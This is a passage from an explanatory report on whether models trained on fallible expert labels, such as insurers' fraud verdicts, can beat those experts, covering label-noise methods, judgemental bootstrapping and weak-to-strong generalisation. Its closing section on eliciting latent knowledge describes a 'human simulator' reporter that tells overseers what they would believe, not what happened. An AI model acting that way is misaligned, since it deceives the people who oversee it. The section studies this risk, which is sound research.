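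A score above the limit needs explaining. Sifar and Srivastava cite chest X-rays, where radiologists' agreement about pneumonia has a kappa of about 0.4, yet researchers have reported models with over 90 per cent accuracy. If half the X-rays showed pneumonia and two equally accurate radiologists erred independently, that kappa would mean each was wrong about 18 per cent of the time. Even a perfect model would then match one radiologist's labels on only about 82 per cent of images. A higher score might mean that the test labels were better than one radiologist's opinion, that the model was overfitted, or that the model had learned systematic errors in the labels.

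The experiment is only indirect evidence about experts because the participants were students. It also measured consistency rather than accuracy, since a choice between gambles has no correct answer. An insurer could still copy the design cheaply by giving its adjusters the same anonymised files twice, some weeks apart.

### Estimating the truth from several experts

If several experts have labelled the same claims, a statistician can try to estimate the true labels and each expert's error rates together. Su recounts that Dawid and Skene developed the classic method in 1979 for clinicians who disagreed about patients. In the two-class version, each expert has a miss rate and a false-accusation rate. The model assumes that experts err independently of one another, given the truth about a claim.

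The calculation alternates between two steps. The first uses the current guesses about the claims to estimate the raters' error rates, and the second uses those error rates to revise the guesses. In this invented example, F means fraud and H means honest:

| Claim | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Starting probability of fraud | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | 1.00 | 0.96 |
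| 2 | F | F | H | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | H | H | F | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 4 | H | H | H | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | F | H | F | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Each claim's starting probability of fraud is the share of raters who labeled it fraud. These probabilities add up to 2.67, so the five claims contain an estimated 2.67 frauds and 2.33 honest claims.

In the first step, rater A flagged claims 1, 2 and 5, which contain an estimated 2.33 of the 2.67 frauds, so A's miss rate is 12.5 per cent. Those claims also contain an estimated 0.67 of the 2.33 honest claims, so A's false-accusation rate is 29 per cent. The same calculation gives B a miss rate of 37.5 per cent and a false-accusation rate of 14 per cent, and C rates of 25 and 43 per cent.

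The second step is to calculate how likely each claim's labels would be if the claim were fraudulent and if it were honest. On claim 5, A and C said fraud and B said honest. The probability of those labels is 0.875 × 0.375 × 0.75 = 0.246 for a fraudulent claim and 0.286 × 0.857 × 0.429 = 0.105 for an honest one. Multiplying by the estimated shares of fraudulent and honest claims, 0.533 and 0.467, gives 0.131 and 0.049. The revised probability of fraud is 0.131 / (0.131 + 0.049), or 0.73.

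Claim 2 also had a two-to-one vote for fraud, but its probability rises to 0.87 because one of its two accusers was B, who rarely accuses honest claimants. On claim 5, the accuser in B's place was C, who often seems to accuse honest claimants. The statistician repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Now suppose C was right about all five claims, and A and B were wrong on claims 2 and 3 because they shared a mistaken belief. The labels are the same, so the calculation is too. It raises the probability of fraud from 0.67 to 0.87 for claim 2, which is honest, and lowers it from 0.33 to 0.13 for claim 3, which is fraudulent. A second round moves these probabilities to 0.97 and 0.04. C made no mistakes but ends up with the worst estimated error rates overall, because the method treats agreement between raters as evidence that they are right.

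Mistakes that experts share are hard to detect when nobody can check the answer. Smyth and colleagues, whose 1994 work Su describes, graded scientists who had marked volcanoes in radar images of Venus. They compared each scientist's labels with an estimate of the truth based on the other scientists' labels, so a mistake common to all of them would have gone unnoticed. Su also cites a 2018 comparison by Holodnak and colleagues, who found that estimates that assume labellers are independent became less reliable as labellers became more dependent on each other.

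Su's own method treats the model's accuracy as an unknown number and estimates a range of plausible values for it. It does not try to settle the correct label for each case first, because mistakes at that stage would carry over into the test. It combines the experts' labels with the model's predictions, since the predictions are also evidence about the truth. In the opening example, the accurate model was right in 19 of its 23 disagreements with the labels. The method also estimates other measures, such as the false-alarm rate.

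Su also shows that several mediocre labellers can provide as much information as one expert, because independent errors tend to cancel out across labellers, as they do across similar claims. But the method requires a model of the labellers' errors and the share of cases in each class, and an insurer that knew both would already have solved much of its problem. Su simulated many of the labels in the experiments and made the labellers independent, so the results support the mathematics but do not show how well the method works on professional judgements. The formulas also allow for dependent labellers if someone can specify the dependence.

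### Learning how reliable each labeller is

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for each claim, while an insurer normally has one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, propose a way to estimate reliability from single labels, provided that the data record who gave each one. They train a language model together with one number per annotator, β, which lies between 0 and 1. For a task with K possible answers, they assume that

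probability of a label = β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K.

An annotator with a β of 1 gives labels that follow the model's predictions, and one with a β of 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts β without an answer key. If an annotator's labels keep conflicting with what the model has learned from similar cases, training lowers that annotator's β, and those labels then influence the model less.

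Ghiasvand and colleagues first used real labels from crowd workers, people who do small online tasks. In one data set, workers had judged whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks. The researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed most with a reference answer and the 150 who agreed least, so the workers differed more than those an employer would ordinarily hire. With one label per comment, the mid-sized model reached 92.4 per cent accuracy with REALM and 84.7 per cent with ordinary training. With all the available labels, it reached 93.5 and 84.6 per cent. Training on majority votes gave 84.9 per cent and training on Dawid–Skene estimates 91.6 per cent. On comments that trained raters of similar quality had labelled for emotion, REALM made almost no difference.

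Another test of REALM used three simulated annotators, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other two only 10 per cent. All three labelled every item in a set of four-choice science questions. REALM reached 56.6 per cent accuracy, ordinary training 44.9 and majority voting 43.0. Dawid–Skene fell to 19.4 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the two bad annotators dominated the estimated consensus. REALM probably succeeded partly because its language model had some knowledge of the subject before training. A fraud model that starts with no knowledge of claims would be less likely to favour the one reliable adjuster's labels.

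None of these experiments used professional expert judgements. Two features of REALM would also cause problems in fraud detection. First, it estimates reliability poorly when there are only two possible answers. In a simulated two-choice task, it assigned a β of only 0.28 to the annotator who was right 90 per cent of the time. Second, it assumes that each annotator is equally reliable on every kind of case, so it could not represent an adjuster who spots staged collisions well but is wrong about neck injuries. If all the adjusters were wrong about neck injuries, the model would learn their view and their labels would look reliable.

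### Splitting disagreement into its sources

Before correcting labels, it helps to know why they differ. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide the variation into parts due to the item, the annotator, the occasion and the pairing of particular annotators. They applied this to 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations again without knowing whose they were.

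Chew and colleagues' results depended on how they defined error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the odds of error varied most between items. The standard deviation, on the log-odds scale used by their statistical model, was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. When they instead counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviation was 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items.

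In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues modelled whether one annotator accepted another's label. Acceptance depended heavily on who was judging (standard deviation 1.08) and on the item (0.97). Particular pairs of annotators also tended to accept or reject each other's reasoning (0.48). The researchers take the overall pattern as evidence that the annotators held different but coherent interpretations, but add that two people may also agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same guidelines.

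That last explanation matters most to an insurer, because a claim is either fraudulent or honest however each adjuster interprets it. An insurer could use this design to find out whether its labels vary because some files are ambiguous, some adjusters are stricter than others, or people judge differently from day to day. The design could not measure a mistake that every adjuster makes, because it treats the consensus as correct. The study covered only one language task with four annotators and did not examine professional judgements.

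### Searching a trained model for wrong labels

Another approach is to look for individual labels that don't fit the rest of the data. A common method, confident learning, trains several models on different parts of the data and flags labels that conflict with the predictions of a model that did not see them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, a preliminary paper dated November 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues try to find wrong labels with a single model that has already memorised its training labels. This is difficult because such a model predicts even the wrong labels with confidence, so its predictions don't show which labels are wrong.

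Li and colleagues look for wrong labels using the gradient, which shows how training on one example would change each of the model's adjustable numbers. Memorising a label makes the gradient small, but the pattern of relative changes remains. A cat picture labelled "dog" produces a pattern typical of neither class. The procedure compares each example's pattern with the average pattern for every class, then tries labelling the example as the closest other class. If the example fits better under the new label, the procedure flags the original label as wrong.

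One test used everyday photographs labelled by human annotators. About 39 per cent of the labels in the sample checked were wrong. After the model had memorised nearly all the labels, the procedure found 72 per cent of the wrong ones, and 97 per cent of the labels it flagged were indeed wrong. Retraining on the full training set without the flagged examples raised accuracy on clean test images from 72.1 to 89.1 per cent. Confident learning reached 90.5 per cent but required training four additional models.

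The procedure worked less well when annotators had confused similar things. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, it found 54 per cent of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28 per cent of those between related ones, such as two kinds of tree. It also worked less well on text than on images. Across nine combinations of text data and language model, it ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one 72 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The average was 96 per cent in 11 image settings with the same type of model.

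Li and colleagues also tested errors that followed a rule, moving 40 per cent of the labels in certain classes to a fixed similar class. The procedure still separated right from wrong labels well, but most labels in the affected classes were correct. The average patterns come from the recorded labels, so the method relies on the correct labels to make the wrong ones stand out. If adjusters labelled almost every honest claim from a low-speed collision as fraud, those claims would help to define the average pattern for fraud, and the procedure would probably accept their labels as correct. The paper uses only photographs, news articles and standard language tasks, so it has no professional judgements that would test this.

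## Psychology experiments: a statistical model of a judge against the judge

Psychologists have tested the ceiling claim directly since the 1960s. They ask an expert to judge a set of cases, fit a simple formula to those judgements without using any outcomes, and then check both the expert and the formula against outcomes from another source. They call this judgemental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the resampling technique that statisticians call bootstrapping. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes it as translating an expert's rules into a quantitative model.

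The formula is usually a linear model. It multiplies each feature of a case, which psychologists call a cue, by a weight and adds the results. Regression finds the weights that bring these sums as close as possible to the expert's ratings.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

The best-known experiment is in *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), which reanalyses data collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients, each with a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Seven hospitals and clinics had diagnosed 47 per cent of them as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, working only from the profiles, rated the patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

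Goldberg fitted a separate linear model to each psychologist's ratings. He measured accuracy as the correlation with the diagnosis, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average model 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated, and the other four trailed by at most 0.01. The result also held for new patients. When Goldberg built the models on half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, the models were more accurate than the psychologists in 86 per cent of the comparisons. When he built them on only a tenth, the figure was 72 per cent.

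The diagnoses were also professional judgements, though they were based on more information than the profiles. Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient samples as "uncontaminated", which in research on tests normally means that the diagnosis was made without using the test scores. The average model scored 0.02 and 0.10 higher than the average psychologist in the two smaller of these samples, but 0.07 lower in the largest. The count of 25 out of 29 therefore makes the overall result look more secure than it is.

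The result also depends on whether the expert is a single judge or a panel. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the panel scored 0.35 and a linear model of the panel scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the random error, so the model had little left to remove. But a panel takes more work, because every member has to judge every case.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) describes a smaller study he did in 1971 in the University of Oregon's psychology department. He compared the admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the ratings that teaching staff later gave the same students. The committee's ratings correlated with the later ones at 0.19, and those of a linear model of the committee at 0.25.

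This is weak evidence by itself. The full sample had 111 students, but the figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 of them because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year. A gap of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The later ratings were also opinions, and they existed only for students the committee admitted, which makes them selective labels.

### The lens model equation

An equation that Tucker published in 1964 shows when a model should beat the judge it imitates. It belongs to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", which treats the judgement and the truth as two separate functions of the same cues. To use it, a researcher fits one linear model to the judge's ratings and another to the true outcomes, and then calculates four quantities:

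- **Re** is the correlation between the true outcomes and the model fitted to them. It measures how well any weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth (the "e" stands for environment).
- **Rs** is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model fitted to them. Psychologists usually call it the judge's consistency (the "s" stands for subject).
- **G** is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
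- **C** is the correlation between what the two models fail to explain. It stands for valid knowledge that the model of the judge leaves out, such as the meaning of an unusual combination of cues, or something the judge noticed that the data do not record.

The judge's accuracy is then

G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

The model of the judge applies its weights with perfect consistency, so its Rs is 1. This makes the second term zero, leaving G × Re as the model's accuracy. On new cases this is only approximate, because the weights come from a limited sample.

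Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.75. If C is zero, the judge scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.47 and the model scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Inconsistency lowers the judge's accuracy by a quarter. If C is 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.71 × 0.66 = 0.19, so the judge scores 0.66, which is higher than the model's score. The two scores are equal when C is about 0.33.

In Goldberg's data, the average psychologist had a G of 0.68, an Re of 0.46, an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07 and knowledge outside the model raised it by about 0.05, so the model was slightly more accurate. For the panel, Rs was 0.89 and C was 0.13. Inconsistency lowered the panel's accuracy by only about 0.04 and the extra knowledge raised it by 0.05, so the panel was more accurate than the model.

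"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rs, because a judge who reliably follows a rule that a weighted sum cannot express will have a low Rs, just like one who gets tired or distracted. The model drops that rule, which reduces its accuracy if the rule is sound (a sound rule raises C) but improves it if the rule is mistaken, because the model then avoids a systematic error as well as random ones.

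This may have happened with Goldberg's psychologists. They believed that telling psychosis from neurosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, but later research did not confirm this. A linear model cannot reproduce such patterns, but a more flexible machine-learning model could learn them from the psychologists' ratings and would then repeat any mistakes the patterns caused.

### Results from other tasks

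In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined this kind of analysis with results from earlier studies. He concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can apply it "blindly" when they have no outcomes to check against. Insurers often lack such outcomes, but whether his advice suits them depends on how much their experts know that the model leaves out.

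Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) covers a much larger collection of 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55 and their models' 0.64, which gives a sense of the usual gain. On average, G was 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C only 0.05. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

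The gain of 0.09 is probably too optimistic for professional work. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as G × Re and acknowledge that a real test requires new cases. More than 200 of the tasks were laboratory experiments, and in 186 the participants could learn over repeated trials, often with feedback. Experts also had more knowledge that the linear models missed, with an average C of 0.17 against 0.03 for novices. C was also higher when judges had to work out the cues for themselves (0.13), as an adjuster does when interviewing a claimant, than when the researchers supplied them (0.03).

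*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which the judges received feedback or had a chance to learn, which brought it closer to working conditions. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the models' average gain over the judges was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10, so these data do not show that modelling an expert helps. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of the 52 tasks as ones where the model did better, but several of the gains they list round to zero at two decimal places.

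One of those tasks is fairly close to fraud detection. Six experienced polygraph interpreters judged from 30 records whether people were telling the truth about a theft, and the researchers knew who had stolen something. The models were less accurate than the interpreters by 0.06. In another study, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from real biopsy slides, and the models were less accurate than the pathologists by 0.01. Most of the other studies used written profiles, which give the judge little information beyond what the model has, and this tends to keep C low and so favours the model. But six interpreters and three pathologists are too few to show how models of experts would do when the experts have more information than a written profile gives.

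Correlations also treat errors in both directions alike, as Karelaia and Hogarth point out, so they do not show whether a model reduced the miss rate, the false-accusation rate or both, which an insurer needs to know. Dawes defends correlations because most social choices involve picking the best few from a group, for which a good ranking is enough. This argument fits an SIU that can do 200 investigations a month better than it fits a decision to refuse one particular claim.

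A study of bank lending counted right and wrong answers, and checked them against bankruptcy, which is more certain than a diagnosis. According to Dawes, Libby asked 43 loan officers in 1976 to use five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly on average, and statistical models of the officers classified 72 per cent correctly. Libby suggested that bootstrapping had failed because his judges were highly skilled.

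Goldberg then noticed that some of the ratios had very uneven distributions, with a few extreme values. When he rescaled them before building the models, 72 per cent of the models beat the officers they imitated, whereas Libby had found that 77 per cent of the officers beat their models. The officers' labels and the bankruptcies were the same in both analyses, so the result depended on how the modeller prepared the features.

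### Random weights do almost as well

Goldberg, Dawes and others said the models succeeded because regression extracts an expert's sound policy from inconsistent behaviour. Dawes later challenged this explanation. He argued that if the models succeed because they capture expertise, an expert's weights should work better than weights from another source.

He and Corrigan tested this in 1974 with five sets of data. They first put all the cues on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Higher test scores, for example, should count in an applicant's favour. They then made 10,000 models for each data set, drawing the size of each weight at random, and averaged the models' accuracy. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

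| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Model fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
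| Staff ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses under an artificial formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Random weights did better than the judges' own weights on three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better on all five. The models of the judges still beat the judges, so the ceiling claim fails on these data. But the improvement may not have come from distilling the judges' expertise, because the relative sizes of their weights added little or nothing.

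Dawes's explanation is that the exact weights seldom matter much once their signs are right. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. The result seems to hold as long as the cues are not negatively correlated. Judges who know roughly which way each cue points will therefore produce a usable model even if they weigh the cues poorly.

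Expert knowledge still goes into the random and equal-weight models, because someone has to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thinks people are good at this and bad at combining the information. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival once a regression had fitted weights to the survival times.

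This suggests that insurers could ask investigators to record what they observed as well as their verdict. Insurers could also compare a model trained on investigators' verdicts with a simple count of red flags, which is an equal-weight model. If the count ranks claims as well as the trained model does, the verdicts have added little beyond the choice of flags. The comparison requires audited claims, and it assumes that each flag points towards fraud. If experts are wrong about a flag's direction, the count will contain that mistake too.

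### Wrong weights that a judge applies consistently

Removing inconsistency can raise a judge's accuracy to at most G × Re. The model still copies any systematic error in the judge's weights, and this error lowers G.

Suppose fraud becomes more likely with the number of a claimant's earlier claims and is unrelated to late reporting, but an adjuster gives the two features equal weight. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, G is 0.71. With an Re of 0.7, an Rs of 0.75 and a C of zero, the adjuster's accuracy is 0.37 and the accuracy of the statistical model of the adjuster is 0.49. A linear model fitted to verified outcomes would reach 0.70.

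The model is clearly more accurate than the adjuster, but it has inherited the adjuster's prejudice against late reporting. It applies the prejudice more consistently, because the adjuster sometimes forgets it or gives it less weight. The adjuster might not hold the delay against an honest driver whose neck began to hurt twelve days after the accident, but the model always would. The inheritance claim can therefore be true of a model even when the ceiling claim is false.

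Cronbach and Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage Goldberg quotes, that modelling several judges together would not remove a misconception they all share. Goldberg also found no reliable way to identify the best judge without looking at outcomes. A psychologist's accuracy was unrelated to how well a linear model fitted their ratings. Psychologists whose ratings were close to the panel average had models about as good as the panel, while those whose ratings differed from it had models that were either much better or much worse. An insurer choosing whose verdicts to train on would face the same problem, because an investigator who often disagrees with colleagues might be the best or the worst of them.

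Where outcomes were available, models fitted to them did better than models of the judges. Dawes gives the comparison for four tasks, and on new cases a linear model fitted to outcomes was ahead on all four, by 0.07 to 0.15. In the bankruptcy task, models fitted to outcomes classified about 78 per cent of firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did better, at 80 per cent, and only 9 of the 43 loan officers beat it.

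## Machine-learning experiments: students trained by weaker or mistaken teachers

Neural networks, the flexible models behind most recent machine learning, can learn the complicated rules that the psychologists' linear models left out, and can even memorise individual wrong labels. It is therefore less obvious that a network would improve on its teacher. Researchers can test whether it does by keeping the correct answers out of training, or mixing them with wrong ones, and then using the correct answers to score the finished model.

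### Wrong labels that outnumber the right ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, took a standard collection of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest level about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. A type of network common in image recognition still classified 91 per cent of new digits correctly. A perceptron, a much simpler model, classified about 40 per cent correctly.

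The network succeeded because the errors were spread evenly. For an image of a seven, about 11 labels in 101 were "seven" and about 10 were each of the other digits. The wrong labels roughly cancelled out, as they do in the theory of random label error, and the right label was left slightly more common than any other. Detecting such a small difference takes a lot of data. With 10 random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy. With 50 random labels per correct one, it needed about 10,000 correct labels, and so half a million random ones. Insurers seldom investigate enough claims to supply that many labels.

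Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others, for example by favouring the digits that a network most easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. With only two labels, "fraud" and "honest", the equivalent condition is that experts label each kind of claim correctly more than half the time. Experts who miss 90 per cent of a type of staged collision do not meet this condition. The errors also depended only on which digit an image showed, and none were confined to certain images of a digit, such as sevens with a crossbar. The results therefore provide little evidence about experts who misjudge one kind of honest claim.

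### Chess players and their blunders

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used mistakes that people had really made. They trained three networks to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each network then played 300 games against a chess engine of known strength to determine its own rating.

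The ratings depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a network turns its probabilities into moves. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move, including blunders, with the probability it predicts for a player in the training data. At a temperature close to 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. At 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of about 1500, higher than the rating of any player whose games they were trained on.

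Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the network can outscore its best teacher only if the temperature is lowered. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained network plays an average of its teachers' moves, and an average cannot score higher than the best teacher. Choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote among the teachers. This vote can beat every teacher if the teachers err at random, or if each plays well in some positions and randomly in others.

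An insurer that applies a cut-off to a fraud score does something very similar. In the earlier example of experts who were right 80 per cent of the time, the model came close to 100 per cent accuracy only because of the cut-off. If it had instead drawn each verdict at random, using its scores as probabilities, it would have been right 80 per cent of the time, like the experts.

The improvement in chess came mostly from a few positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different positions, the vote avoids most of their blunders.

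The third network did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players' games were not diverse enough. In common positions, moves varied most in the data up to 1000 and least in the data up to 1500. If players share a mistake, the majority vote repeats it. Three data sets are not much evidence for this explanation, and the researchers could measure diversity only in common positions, which excluded most of the middle game. They found the same pattern in an artificial task with five simulated experts, where a model beat the best expert when the experts' errors were diverse and the temperature was low.

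The records included the result of each game, so the training data contained some information about outcomes, although the training did not favour the winner's moves. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the effect only removes errors. It is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A majority vote needs teachers who make different mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model could surpass a single teacher whose errors depended on the case. They wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

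They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, making mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a performance they called the strong ceiling. Their measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

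If the teacher is right on 60 per cent of test cases, the student on 72 per cent and the ceiling model on 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60 per cent of the gap. The research group EleutherAI points out in its work on the method that a student that copied its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 0.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when taught by a far weaker model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a term to the loss function that rewarded confident predictions, even those that contradicted the teacher. Results were much poorer for reward modelling (predicting which chatbot answers people prefer). *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) also lists chess puzzles among the difficult tasks and reports that the student in these experiments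 sometimes learned to mimic its teacher.

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student had learned before the experiment. GPT-4 had already trained on a vast amount of text, so the teacher's labels mainly had to indicate which task to perform. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly explains how a student with 60 per cent accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70 per cent accuracy and reach 75 per cent. If the two models get different cases right, the student can combine its own knowledge with the teacher's.

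The ceiling claim is therefore false for these language tasks, even though the teacher's errors were not random. But the student had a source of information besides the labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people performing such tasks well, which may have made its abilities artificially easy to bring out. A fraud model trained from scratch has no such source. A language model that reads whole claim files might have one, though its training text would also include people's mistaken beliefs about fraud.

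### When a student copies its teacher's mistakes

Since 2025, several theoretical papers have examined which of the teacher's errors a student does not repeat. They use models simple enough to analyze exactly, so their results help explain the mechanism but do not predict how a particular system will behave.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's expected gain to how far its final predictions are from the teacher's. They find that a gain is more likely when the student approximates an average over the different teachers that training might have produced. Averaging removes errors specific to one teacher's training, but it cannot remove a mistake that all of those teachers would have made.

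*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for linear regression. The student can filter out much of the random variation in the teacher's labels, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent creates "an immediate performance ceiling". For example, suppose fraud depends on a claimant's earlier claims and on links to a particular garage, and these two features are uncorrelated. If the teacher doesn't use garage links, its labels don't vary with them. A student with data on both features will then learn to give garage links no weight, although it would have learned to use them from correct labels.

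The improvement can be large when the errors are of the removable kind. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) describe a case in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of 0.01. Their result applies to one idealised type of network and target, and they find smaller gains or none for other targets and lengths of training.

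A student may correct its teacher's errors early in training and copy them later, so further training can make it worse. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds this pattern in a simplified image network with plentiful data. An insurer that decides when to stop training by checking agreement with held-out expert labels might not notice the change, because agreement could keep rising while accuracy against the truth falls.

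Several explanations of how a student outperforms its teacher give the student an advantage, such as early stopping, greater capacity or stronger regularisation, which discourages extreme weights. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with none of these advantages. In its linear example, the student sees only a limited number of cases labelled by the teacher, so it lacks the freedom to reproduce the teacher exactly. An imperfect copy improves on the teacher only if what it fails to reproduce is mostly error, so a small training set does not by itself protect against the teacher's mistakes.

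The mix of cases also matters. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies data in which a feature points to the right answer in some groups of cases and the wrong answer in others. Part of the student's error is guaranteed to be no larger than the teacher's, but only if each group makes up the same share of the data that trained the teacher and the data the teacher labels. The guarantee would not apply to investigators who gained their experience on referred claims and then label a random sample, because those shares would differ.

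### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers worry about a severe form of copying, in which a model has information that its human teachers lack but learns to give the answer they would give. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, calls the problem of getting that information out of the model "eliciting latent knowledge". In its standard example, a camera films a diamond. One AI system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show. A second, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal calculations and learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers by watching the video.

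The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two reporters that this training might produce. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happened | Label from a person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
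| A thief took it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief hacked the camera and took it | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If 30 of 1,000 training examples are like the last row, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 970, so training favours the simulator. If the researchers removed every example that people could have got wrong, both reporters would match all the remaining labels. The outcome would then depend on something other than the labels, such as which reporter is simpler to learn, and that may be the human simulator.

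The centre offered prizes for ways round this and received 197 proposals. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the translator gives different answers for a safe diamond and a hidden theft, while the simulator gives the same answer for both. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random. In another proposal, a thief raises a screen showing a false film of the room, a little faster on each attempt. When the thief is fast enough to raise it between two frames of the video, the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the room has changed from the previous attempt. Penalising such jumps would favour the translator, unless the predictor stores its information in a form where a small change can greatly alter the meaning, as adding "not" to a sentence does.

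These are worst-case arguments, and some of the counterexamples rest on assumptions that the centre itself calls pessimistic. The arguments show that good agreement with human labels cannot rule out a human simulator, for the same reason that an insurer's labels could not reveal the fraud rate among claims like claim A. They do not show that any existing model is a human simulator.

The experiments may understate the risk that a model will copy a human teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues note that GPT-4 may not have learned the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas future systems will probably have detailed representations of how people behave, which could make human errors easier to copy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that if training rewards research that human judges approve of, the mistakes that survive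 will tend to be the ones those judges are least likely to notice. A second human check would then catch fewer of them than its record on work done by people suggests.

### Training without human labels

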